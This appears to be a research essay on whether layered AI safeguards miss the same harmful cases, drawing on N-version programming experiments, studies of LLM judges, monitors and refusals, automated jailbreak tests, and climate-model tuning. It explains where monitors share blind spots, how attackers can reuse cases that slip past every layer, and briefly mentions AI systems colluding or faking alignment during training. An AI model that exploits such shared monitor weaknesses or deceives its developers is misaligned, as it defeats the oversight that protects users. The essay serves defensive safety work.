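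Even rare hard cases can make the calculation wrong. Eckhardt and Lee made up an example in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among 5 programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in this example it takes 17 programs.

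The model describes the average over all the pairs that developers might build, so a particular pair can do better or worse. It is also hard to apply in advance, because estimating θ for even one case would take many separately built layers. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) therefore concludes that the level of dependence between two versions has to be measured rather than assumed.

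### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known measurement is an experiment that John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California published in 1986 and later defended in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Twenty-seven students at the two universities each wrote their own version of the same Pascal program, without communicating with each other. The program takes radar readings and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each run produces 241 yes-or-no results. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed from version to version so that they would not filter out faults the versions had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 results was wrong.

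The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 127, according to the software blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Many of the faults behind the shared failures seemed unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs. But the same inputs triggered them, as one would expect if some inputs are harder than others.

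Redundancy still improved reliability on average in Knight and Leveson's experiment. When they combined the versions in threes and took the majority answer, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. Littlewood and colleagues point out that people who cite the experiment against N-version programming tend to leave this out. They add that some of the trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Independent versions with the same average failure rate would have brought the trios' average down to about 0.0000015, a much larger improvement.

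Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and from former students. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the technique as a controlled process, with communication protocols and isolation rules that make the teams' work as independent as possible. The critics said that, by that standard, Knight and Leveson had studied casual classroom work on a small problem, with too little testing. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults beforehand.

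Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than the UCLA versions with published failure rates. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which served only to screen out unsuitable versions. The critics also cited a later UCLA study in which versions rarely contained identical faults. But different faults can cause failures on the same input, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the study had tested for independence. A NASA-led experiment with 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics, did test for independence and also rejected it. The critics' case for independence was therefore still a conjecture. Knight and Leveson accepted that using students was a real weakness of all these experiments, and that their own result might not extend to other programs.

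AI coding agents have now made it easy to repeat the experiment without students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents running 23 different models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

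Of the 17,296 possible trios behind that average, 11,844 never failed. The others must therefore have failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more often than a typical single version. Changing the programming language hardly helped either. Shape of Code counts 426 inputs on which at least two Pascal versions failed, and 424 each for Python and Rust. Since there were only 429 shared failures in all, at least 416 inputs must have caused two or more versions to fail in each of the three languages. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Safeguards trained on the same written policy could likewise share misses wherever the policy is unclear. The repeat used the same small problem, so it does not resolve the objection about scale.

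### Layers with different weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended their model to versions that teams develop by different methods. A case that is difficult for method A may be easy for method B, so each case has two difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, and:

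joint miss rate = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two layers miss fewer cases together than they would if they failed independently. Even with a positive covariance, a mixed pair cannot on average do worse than the worse of the two same-method pairs, but it can do worse than the better one. Littlewood and colleagues warn that method B may fail on very different cases from method A and still be so much less reliable that two layers built with method A would be the better choice.

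It is unclear how commonly layers in real systems fail together less often than independent layers would. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call "rather a contrived" case. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood and colleagues consider a nuclear reactor with two protection programs, one monitoring temperature and the other pressure. Either can shut the reactor down, just as any layer in a stack can block a request. Although the programs monitor different things, they expect positive correlation, because a situation that is hard for the builders of one program may also be hard for the builders of the other.

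An invented example shows how much a negative covariance can matter. Half of all harmful cases are type 1, such as requests about biology, and half are type 2, such as requests about computer attacks. Layer A catches type 1 well, and layer B catches type 2 well.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | All harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by layer A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Missed by layer B | 18% | 2% | 10% |
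| Missed by both, if independent within each type | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

Within each type, the joint miss rate is 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036, so 36 out of 10,000 harmful cases get past both layers. Multiplying the layers' overall miss rates of 10% would give 100. The covariance is −0.0064, and φ = −0.07. Two separately built layers that both resembled layer A would also have overall miss rates of 10%, but together they would miss (0.02² + 0.18²)/2 = 1.64% of cases, or 164.

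The stack therefore stops 64 more cases in 10,000 than we would expect from its layers' miss rates. If the developer chose layer B because it is strong where layer A is weak, and recorded that reason, this is ordinary good design. But the layers may differ only because their training data came from different suppliers, in which case the extra protection is unplanned, like the crude filter's excess blocking. Testing either layer's overall miss rate would not reveal this protection, and a change to layer B could remove it without raising B's miss rate.

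The figure of 36 is also optimistic, because it assumes independence within each type. Littlewood and colleagues expect cases of one type to cause similar problems for both layers, so that some positive correlation remains inside each type. They split the total accordingly:

joint miss rate = p_A p_B + covariance between types + average covariance within types

In the example, a correlation of 0.1 within each type adds 0.0054. The joint miss rate is then 0.0100 − 0.0064 + 0.0054 = 0.0090, or 90 cases in 10,000, and the overall φ is −0.01. The two effects are substantial but nearly cancel, much as the energy errors did in the Max Planck model, so a developer who measured the overall φ would probably conclude, wrongly, that the layers fail independently. The cancellation depends on the mix of cases, and if the stack received only one type, φ would be 0.1.

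### Three or more layers

Correlations between pairs of layers are not enough to predict what three layers miss together. In the earlier example, a fifth of the cases each defeat half of all possible layers, and the rest defeat none. One layer misses 10% of cases, two together miss 5%, and three together miss 0.2 × 0.5³ = 2.5%, so each additional layer halves the joint miss rate.

Suppose instead that 4.7% of cases defeat every possible layer, and each of the others defeats one layer in 18. One layer again misses 10% and two again miss 5%, so φ is 0.44 as before. But three layers miss 4.7%, and adding more layers will not reduce that. Someone who tested the layers only in pairs could not tell whether the third was worth having. To measure the joint miss rate of the whole stack, testers have to run all its layers on the same cases.

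Yang proposes a way to summarise the result as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, all with the same typical miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If k layers are independent, their joint miss rate is gᵏ and n equals k. In one of Yang's measurements, two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and together missed 5.2%, so n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. If layers A and B in the two-type example are independent within each type, n = ln 0.0036 / ln 0.1 ≈ 2.4, which is more than the actual number of layers.

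The lowest possible value of n is not always 1. Because the joint rate cannot exceed the smallest miss rate in the stack, n cannot fall below a floor:

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 when the layers have equal miss rates. With miss rates of 1% and 50%, g is about 7.1% and the floor is about 1.74. A developer who measured n = 1.74 for that pair might think the layers were nearly independent, even though the weaker one caught nothing that the stronger one missed. Yang therefore reports the floor beside each value of n, and also a rescaled figure, (n − floor)/(k − floor), which is 0 when the overlap is complete and 1 when the layers are independent.

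A higher n also doesn't necessarily mean a safer stack. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful cases have n = 2 and let through 25%, while two layers that miss the same 1% have n = 1 and let through only 1%. A developer needs the joint miss rate to judge how safe the stack is, and n to judge how much protection is lost because the layers miss the same cases.

### False alarms combine differently

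A harmful case has to get past every layer, but a single layer is enough to block a harmless one. If two layers raise false alarms on shares f₁ and f₂ of harmless cases, the stack blocks:

f₁ + f₂ − (share that both layers block)

Two layers that each have a 5% false-alarm rate block 9.75% of harmless cases if their false alarms are independent, 5% if the false alarms coincide completely, and 10% if they never coincide. Four such layers with independent false alarms block 18.5%. Adding a layer cannot raise the joint miss rate or lower the share of harmless cases that the stack blocks.

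Overlap therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of error. A stack is less safe when its layers miss the same harmful cases, but it blocks fewer legitimate requests when their false alarms overlap, because two layers that block the same innocent question do no more harm than one. The ideal pair would miss different harmful cases and raise false alarms on the same harmless ones. A developer has to measure the two correlations separately, one on harmful cases and the other on harmless ones.

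These calculations apply to layers that can each block a case alone, but some layers block only in combination. OpenAI's topical classifier and safety reasoner, for example, block a response only if both flag it. The formula for misses then applies to false alarms, and vice versa. If each missed 10% of harmful cases and raised false alarms on 5% of harmless ones, with independent errors, the pair would miss 19% of harmful cases and raise false alarms on 0.25% of harmless ones. A developer should treat this pair as one layer with a miss rate of 19% before calculating what it and the other layers miss together.

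## How to measure whether real safeguards miss the same cases

Three studies published between August and October 2026 measured the overlap in what AI safeguards miss. Safeguards built on language models often missed the same cases, even when the models came from different companies. But the size of the overlap depended heavily on the testers' choices, such as which cases to use and what to count as a miss.

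### Running every layer on every case

In a live stack, a request that one layer blocks usually never reaches the next. The logs then show how the second layer handled the requests the first one missed, but not how it would have handled the ones the first one caught. To measure how much the layers' misses overlap, testers need to run every layer on the same labelled cases and record every verdict, even after one layer has blocked. For layers that already protect users, they can use a shadow run, which records a layer's verdicts on real or test traffic without acting on them.

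Yang tested safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. The test set contained 1,119 proposed actions, of which a safeguard should block 560 and allow 379. The other 180 called only for a warning, and Yang left them out of the error rates. One layer was a list of 174 rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The other four were judges, language models that read the action and return a verdict. OpenAI made one judge and Anthropic made three.

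For any two layers, the verdicts on harmful cases reduce to four counts. Yang's figures give these counts for the rule layer and one of the judges:

| | Judge catches | Judge misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer catches | 433 | 52 | 485 |
| Rule layer misses | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| Total | 501 | 59 | 560 |

If the two layers failed independently, they would miss about 75 × 59 / 560 ≈ 8 of the same actions, and they missed 7. The same judge is also in the pair that counted as about 1.3 independent layers. That pair had 29 joint misses, compared with about 6 expected if its layers failed independently. Testers can repeat the count on harmless cases to see how much the layers' false alarms overlap.

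Counts of shared misses are reliable only if the labels are correct. If someone labels a harmless request as harmful, every good layer will "miss" it, and the layers will seem to share a weakness. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes this problem in a multiple-choice test of 37 language models. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same "wrong" answer because the test was flawed.

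Using a language model to label the cases creates the opposite risk. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a model acting as judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. A model that labels safety tests could likewise mark a harmful request as harmless when the layers under test make the same mistake, and the results would not show that joint miss. For one of the three sets of cases in Yang's study, a person relabelled all 224 cases without seeing the original labels, and the researchers dropped the 31 on which the labels differed. Dropping them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it may also have removed some of the hardest cases.

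Testers also have to keep hints out of the cases. Yang's cases came with written descriptions, and many contained a word that revealed the answer. When one judge could read the descriptions, its misses on the relabelled set fell from seven to none. Yang therefore hid the descriptions from the judges for the main results.

Finally, testers need enough cases. On one of Yang's sets, which had 129 dangerous actions, the rule layer and the judge never missed the same one, whichever judge was used. At 95% confidence, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Testers should also log which version of each model answered, because a provider can switch versions partway through a test, as happened to Yang.

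### Scoring cases that go to a human

A layer may refer a case to a human instead of blocking it or letting it through. Testers have to settle in advance whether a referral counts as a catch. In Yang's study, the OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other layers each referred between 2 and 17. The OpenAI judge missed 1.4% of the actions if referrals count as catches, and 9.8% if only blocks count.

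Yang reports that counting requests for review as catches reversed five conclusions, each time in favor of the judge that deferred most. That judge looked the most accurate of the four and seemed to share fewer misses with the others. Adding a fourth judge seemed to catch 21 more cases across the stacks Yang compared, but 8 of those were requests for review. Mixing judges from different companies seemed to help about twice as much as under the stricter count, which excludes such requests. The rule layer's advantage over a second judge looked inconsistent, although under the stricter count it was significant in all 12 comparisons on one set of cases. Some of these are changes of degree more than reversals, but any of them could lead a developer to choose the wrong layer.

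The right score depends on how human reviewers handle escalated actions, and Yang had no data on reviewers. A developer who has reviewers can test them as another layer. For example, if they wrongly approved a fifth of the 47 escalated actions, the judge and the reviewers together would miss about 3.1% of dangerous actions. A developer without this measurement can report both scores, as Yang does. The results below use the stricter score.

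### Separating hard cases from shared weaknesses

If two layers miss many of the same cases, they may share a weakness, such as a gap in their training data. Or some cases may be hard for most layers, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

To tell these explanations apart, testers can score each case's difficulty and compare the two layers only on cases of similar difficulty. The score is usually based on how many other layers miss the case, because it must not use the verdicts of the two layers being compared. If the two layers fail independently among equally difficult cases, difficulty explains the whole overlap. In the earlier example, a fifth of cases are hard, and half of all possible layers miss each one. φ is 0.44 across all cases but zero among the hard ones.

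The share of joint misses that difficulty explains depends on which other layers are used to score difficulty. When Yang scored difficulty for each pair of judges by the errors of the other two judges, it accounted for 61.8% of the joint misses beyond what independence predicts. Adding the rule layer to the score lowered this to 48.1%, and also counting reviews as catches lowered it to 31.8%. The rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which cases are hard for a judge, so including them makes the score less informative. Yang concludes that the data are not enough to determine the true share. A poor measure of difficulty would also leave some of these misses unexplained, so the unexplained part is not evidence of a shared weakness.

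### Four judges and a list of rules

Measured in multiplication-equivalent layers, two judges were worth little more than one layer, and the rule layer with a judge was worth about two.

| Stack | Joint misses, of 560 dangerous actions | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (6 pairs) | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three judges from one company | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
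| Rule layer and one judge (4 pairs) | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The rule layer combined with any one judge missed fewer actions than all four judges combined. The median correlation between the rule layer's misses and a judge's misses was 0.014, compared with 0.43 between two judges. The rule layer was no more accurate than the judges, but it tended to miss different cases, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

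Using judges from different companies helped much less. Yang added a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pairing it with each of the other four gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing judges from a single company.

In Yang's tests, a layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to its value in the stack. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Yang then added the rule layer to each possible stack of three judges, with and without the pack, and counted the extra dangerous actions it caught. The total over the four stacks was 86 both times, because nearly all the actions the pack newly caught were already caught by every judge. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions but still caught nine that the judges had let through.

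The pack's results also show that a measure of overlap can mislead. On the set of cases where the pack had most of its effect, it lowered the number of equivalent layers for every pairing of the rule layer with a judge, for one pairing from 1.96 to 1.71. But each pairing let through as many dangerous actions as before. The pack had removed rule-layer misses that the judges already caught, so shared misses made up a larger part of those that remained.

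There are several reasons not to treat the rule layer as a general remedy. It missed 52.9% of dangerous actions on a set that its rules were not written to cover, and a layer that misses half of all cases stops only about half of what its partner misses, even if their misses are independent. All three sets came from the project that built the rule layer. On a set from another team, where every layer missed most cases, the overlap between the rule layer's misses and the judges' was only about midway between complete overlap and what independence would produce. Yang's planned test also failed to establish independence, mostly because there was too little data.

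The contrast between rules and judges changed less than the individual miss rates when Yang repeated the test with different versions of the Anthropic models. One judge's misses fell from 95 to 21 (counting reviews as catches), but pairs of judges were still equivalent to only 1.20 to 1.37 layers, while the rule layer with a judge was equivalent to 1.88 to 2.18.

### Monitors and the model's own refusals

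A monitor should be compared with the model's own refusal layer, but most evaluations leave that layer out. Catching a request adds no protection if the model would refuse it anyway, so Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested monitors separately on requests a model refuses and requests it answers.

The study used Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT and 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks, each in three wordings. Karne sampled eight responses to every request and counted the request as answered if the model complied at least once. Four of the seven monitors were classifiers that read the request, and three used the model's activations. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

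The model answered 340 of the 647 requests when they used the wording that worked best on it. Every monitor caught a smaller share of these than of the requests the model refused. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones, a ratio of 6.4 before rounding. The smallest ratio was 1.1, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones.

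The miss correlation between each monitor and the model's refusals, calculated from Karne's rates, is between 0.08 and 0.31 for the four classifiers and between 0.42 and 0.49 for the three monitors that use activations. On these figures, the monitors that read the model's activations were a less independent check than the classifiers. Llama Guard 3 has the highest ratio but a correlation of only 0.31, because it caught few requests of either kind.

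Karne has some evidence that the model and the monitors share a mechanism. Both seem to treat a surface feature of the wording as a sign of harm. When Karne shifted one classifier's activations along this feature and left the text unchanged, the classifier flagged all of the answered requests in the test, up from 26%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Karne changed the suspected cause directly, but it comes from only one classifier.

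Combining monitors helped little in Karne's test of 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them. Adding a second classifier, WildGuard, reduced the misses to 108 but raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.8%. With its threshold loosened to give the same 1.8% rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, only eight more than the two monitors together.

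When Karne limited the stack's false-alarm rate to 1%, gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard both needed stricter thresholds. Together they missed 163 of the 344 requests, more than the 153 the better one had missed alone. All seven monitors under the same limit missed 184. Karne attributes this to the monitors missing the same kind of request, and 15 of the 21 possible pairs did miss more together than they would have if their misses were independent. But the excess was never more than 23 requests. For gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard, the limit on false alarms added more misses than the overlap did. Even with independent misses, they would have missed 149 at the stricter thresholds, only four fewer than the better one alone.

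The number of missed requests also depends on how the monitors are combined. When Karne averaged the two monitors' scores instead of flagging a request whenever either one did, the same pair missed 133 requests. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the false-alarm rate constant and test the combination rule the developer will use.

All of Karne's requests were single messages in English. The best monitor's verdicts changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

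### Three meanings of "failing together"

Tests with attackers can also overstate how often two layers miss the same prompts if results are compared by task. Suppose an attacker gets a harmful task past layer A with one prompt and past layer B with another. The tester will record that both layers failed on the task, although each might have blocked the prompt that beat the other. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes this kind of joint failure from two layers missing the same prompt and from an attacker getting past the assembled stack. None of the three predicts the others, and Alotaibi and Ahmed say that an earlier version of their work confused the first two.

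They measured all three on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, using 100 harmful tasks. They ran automated attacks against each safeguard separately, three times each. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the strongest one, the correlation between the tasks on which the attacks succeeded ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like substantial overlap.

The attacks involve chance, however, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran them repeatedly against the model with no safeguards. The results of two such runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, while the baseline varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs. The test therefore gave no sign that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond what the tasks and the attack produced. Adjusting for how often each task succeeded against the unprotected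 model removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. On a second model, Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34%.

Testers also need to compare safeguards with the unprotected model, or they could mistake safeguards that do nothing for safeguards with a common flaw. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. Two of them had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked any prompts. Both passed on the model's own response every time, so their results matched each other and those of the model with no safeguards. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts.

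Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmless prompts with each safeguard alone and then with the assembled stack. At least one safeguard caused the system to refuse 60 of them. The stack refused 83, including all of those 60 and another 23 that no single safeguard had caused the system to refuse. Two of the safeguards altered the prompt or the model's instructions, and the combination produced refusals that neither caused alone. The usual rule for combining false alarms doesn't account for this because it assumes that layers only block or pass a case.

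The assembled stack also stopped fewer attacks than the separate tests predicted. Without the strongest safeguard, which blocked nearly everything, the remaining six let through 57% of attacks, while the prediction was 47%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards, but chance probably accounts for part of it, because the prediction includes only tasks on which separate attacks happened to beat every safeguard. For two filters that blocked almost nothing, the prediction was 65%, but the assembled pair let through 72%, the same as the better filter alone. These filters interacted too little to explain that gap. The test with harmless prompts didn't involve searching for a successful attack, so its result is much better evidence that assembling the layers changes how they behave.

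These are small, old models, and the figures may not carry over to current ones. Correlations are also informative only when each layer misses a reasonable number of cases, which will be a problem when testing better systems. In this study, the full stack with its strongest safeguard let through about 2% of attacks on Vicuna and none of 300 on Llama-2, which left almost nothing to compare.

### Evidence from outside safety testing

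Research on ordinary questions gives some reason to expect language-model judges to miss the same cases. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on rating job applicants. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and about 13%, respectively. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

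These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both fail, not how often both fail, so they are not miss correlations. Two safeguards that both let a harmful request through have necessarily made the same mistake, so this measure would always be 100% for them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to φ. They start from how often two models agree and correct for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

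similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because two independent layers that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases. For yes-or-no verdicts from two layers with equal miss rates, the formula gives φ. Goel and colleagues' full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. They found that similarity rose with capability across 130 models, even between models from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after allowing for accuracy. If this holds for safety, a monitor that resembles the model it checks would be more likely to approve that model's mistakes.

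*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations (0.74 to 0.82) between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is inevitable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. None of this research tested safeguards, so Yang's results are more direct evidence about them.

Overlap is harder to measure for the methods developers use to train safe behavior. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) compared seven such methods by argument rather than measurement, asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The conditions include AI systems colluding with one another and a model learning early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals.

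Three methods that fit easily into current practice had nearly identical weaknesses. They train a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or on the judgments of a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai consider training on AI ratings and training on a weaker supervisor's judgments vulnerable to the same six conditions, and training on human ratings vulnerable to five of those six. Two other methods complemented each other much better. One trains models by having them debate before a human judge, and the other finds and alters the activations linked to concepts such as honesty. The only condition that clearly threatens both is that a model might behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

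Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and two methods that share a failure condition may still fail on different occasions. Some of their entries are also debatable. They describe one method, which trains AI systems on small, human-chosen subtasks, as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but list it as prone to neither in their summary table. Their comparison is most useful for deciding which combinations to test.

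### When an attacker chooses the cases

One objection to all these measurements is that an intelligent attacker can make them irrelevant. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an attacker can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each. A capable enough attacker might get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case one very strong layer would be better.

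Yang's figures show why this objection is serious. Only 7 of 560 dangerous actions got past both the rule layer and one judge, but an attacker who finds one of the seven can keep reusing it, so the joint miss rate for that attacker is 100%. Yang therefore warns developers not to rely on the measured independence of two layers to stop someone who is searching for what both miss.

The measurements also depend on the attack. The strongest safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study let through 3% of attempts by one automated attack and 19% by another, although the second attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The other six safeguards did better against the second attack. A developer who had tested with only one attack would have misjudged how much the stack depended on its strongest layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend reporting any measure of overlap with the attack and model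 that produced it.

Testers can account for attackers by attacking the assembled stack or by recording which layers fail together under attack. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) recorded which AI payment-approval monitors failed together. The monitors that an attack fooled into approving a fraud relied on the same source of evidence.

Not every harmful request comes from a skilled attacker. Karne found the overlap between monitors and refusals even though nobody was searching for weaknesses in the monitors. OscarD also accepts that layers with less correlated failures can be very useful, even if each has only a small chance of stopping an attack or merely makes it harder to carry out.

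The objection therefore weakens good results much more than bad ones. If two layers miss the same ordinary requests, an attacker does not need to search for a way past both. If the layers rarely miss the same requests, the developer has evidence about requests like those in the test, but still has to find out how long the stack holds against a deliberate attack.

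## How to find protection that nobody designed

A developer who has only an end-to-end result cannot tell which layers produced it, or whether a strong layer is compensating for a weak one. For example, two hypothetical stacks, P and Q, each have a filter followed by a classifier, and the two layers in each stack miss harmful requests independently of each other.

| | Stack P | Stack Q |
|---|---|---|
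| Missed by the filter | 10% | 20% |
| Missed by the classifier | 40% | 20% |
| Missed by both | 4% | 4% |
| Missed by both in a new language, where either filter misses 60% | 24% | 12% |

An end-to-end test with 1,000 harmful requests would find about 40 joint misses in either stack. Then users begin writing in a language that both filters handle badly. The classifiers do as well as before, but P now lets through twice as many harmful requests as Q.

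No one could have predicted this from the test, because it measures only the product of the two miss rates, and many pairs of rates have a product of 4%. For example, a filter that misses 4% and a classifier that catches nothing would also pass the test, but together they would let through 60% in the new language. Testing with more requests would measure the product more precisely but would not show which pair of rates produced it.

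This is called equifinality, which means that different settings give the same total but respond differently to change. P, which has the miss rates of the stack with the crude filter, would do better than Q if the classifiers weakened instead. If they each missed 60%, P would let through 6% and Q 12%. The developer can't know which changes are dangerous without knowing which stack it has.

### Two rain settings and one radiation balance

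Different combinations of model settings can fit the same observations equally well, a problem called equifinality. Beven and Binley formalised it in 1992 for models of how water moves through the landscape, and climate modellers face it whenever they tune clouds to match the radiation balance. In *Towards Resolving Equifinality in Aerosol-Cloud Radiative Forcing Through Process-Level Constraints* (August 2026), Stanford, Mahfouz and colleagues tested which extra measurements would expose a wrong combination of settings.

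The researchers varied two settings for rain in a climate model from the US Department of Energy. One scales the rate at which cloud droplets merge into the first drizzle drops, and the other scales the rate at which those drops grow by collecting more droplets. The researchers tried 50 pairs of settings, running each with the air pollution of 2010 and again with that of about 1850. The difference between the two runs shows how much pollution cools the planet by changing clouds. They used the unmodified model's output as the "observations", so they knew the right answer in advance.

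Settings that matched the sunlight and infrared radiation leaving the planet, each with an uncertainty of 2 W/m², still gave two different answers. One was a cooling of about 0.78 W/m², close to the true value, and the other was about 0.95 W/m². The settings ranged from rare but heavy rain to frequent but light rain, and the clouds were about equally bright across that range. Near the light-rain end, the clouds of 1850 were so fragile that adding pollution changed them drastically, which produced the false answer of 0.95 W/m². This fragility did not show up in the present-day radiation.

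The team then added a measurement of the liquid water in the clouds. This removed the false answer when the measurement's uncertainty was 5% or 20%, but not when it was 50%. Adding the actual rates of the two rain processes removed it in all three cases. But the rates alone were not enough, because they also matched a model that rained so efficiently that its clouds ran short of water, which brought the rates back down to normal.

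Satellites cannot measure these rates directly, so Stanford and colleagues tried substitutes that satellites can observe, such as how often it rains and how much rain reaches the surface. The false answer remained when uncertainties were 20% or more, because the substitutes depend on the state of the cloud as well as on the process that makes the rain.

The success of the process rates is not very surprising, since the team had varied those same two processes. Stanford and colleagues reply that feedbacks in the model also affect the rates, so the settings alone don't determine them. They present the result as a best case. A real model has many more uncertain settings, and its formulas contain errors too.

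Developers of safeguards are better placed because they can measure a layer's miss rate directly by running it alone. But the counts in their live logs resemble the satellite substitutes. Of every 1,000 harmful requests, P's classifier blocks 60 and Q's blocks 160. Much of that difference is because P's filter lets half as many harmful requests through to its classifier as Q's does, so the counts do not show how good either classifier is.

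### Clouds that hid a radiation error

Tuning can create compensating errors as well as conceal them. In *Investigating cloud–radiation error compensations stemming from climate model calibration*, Coulon-Decorzens, Hourdin and Villefranque put a known error into one part of a model, and tuning changed another part in a way that masked the error.

The error was in the radiation scheme, which computes how much sunlight clouds reflect. A full scheme accounts for light that passes through the sides of clouds, but a simpler one ignores it. Ignoring it makes clouds reflect about 10 W/m² too much when the sun is overhead and too little by about the same amount when the sun is low.

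The researchers first gave both schemes "perfect clouds", taken from a simulation detailed enough to resolve individual clouds. Any remaining error in the sunlight had to come from the radiation scheme. Next, they replaced the perfect clouds with clouds that the climate model computed, and tuned 13 of its settings to bring the reflected sunlight as close as possible to the reference at three sun angles.

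With the full scheme, the tuned clouds stayed realistic. Their peak cloud fraction, the share of the cloudiest level that clouds cover, was off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. With the simpler scheme, the average error was 9.4 points, in scenes where the correct value was only 3% to 11%. The tuning had added cloud to make up for sunlight that the simpler scheme failed to reflect when the sun was low.

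Part of this excess came instead from the other radiation settings, which suited the full scheme but not the simpler one. When Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues repeated the experiment with a compromise between the two, the errors were 4.4 points with the full scheme and 8.4 with the simpler one.

They then tested their explanation by changing the target to the average over eight sun angles, where the too-bright and too-dim errors largely cancel. If the low-sun error had caused the clouds to drift, the drift should now disappear. It mostly did, with errors of 3.7 and 4.8 points. But the simpler scheme's error at low sun grew, because the target no longer penalised it. A developer who tunes a stack to its average miss rate across languages takes the same risk, since the stack can be strict in one language and lax in another.

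The experiment used only four cloud scenes and one target, sunlight, so it doesn't show how much of the cloud error in full climate models arises this way.

### Ruling out settings instead of picking the best

Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues tuned their simulated clouds by history matching, which rules out settings that clearly fail and keeps all the others. Ordinary tuning looks for the best setting and may settle on one that works because its errors cancel out.

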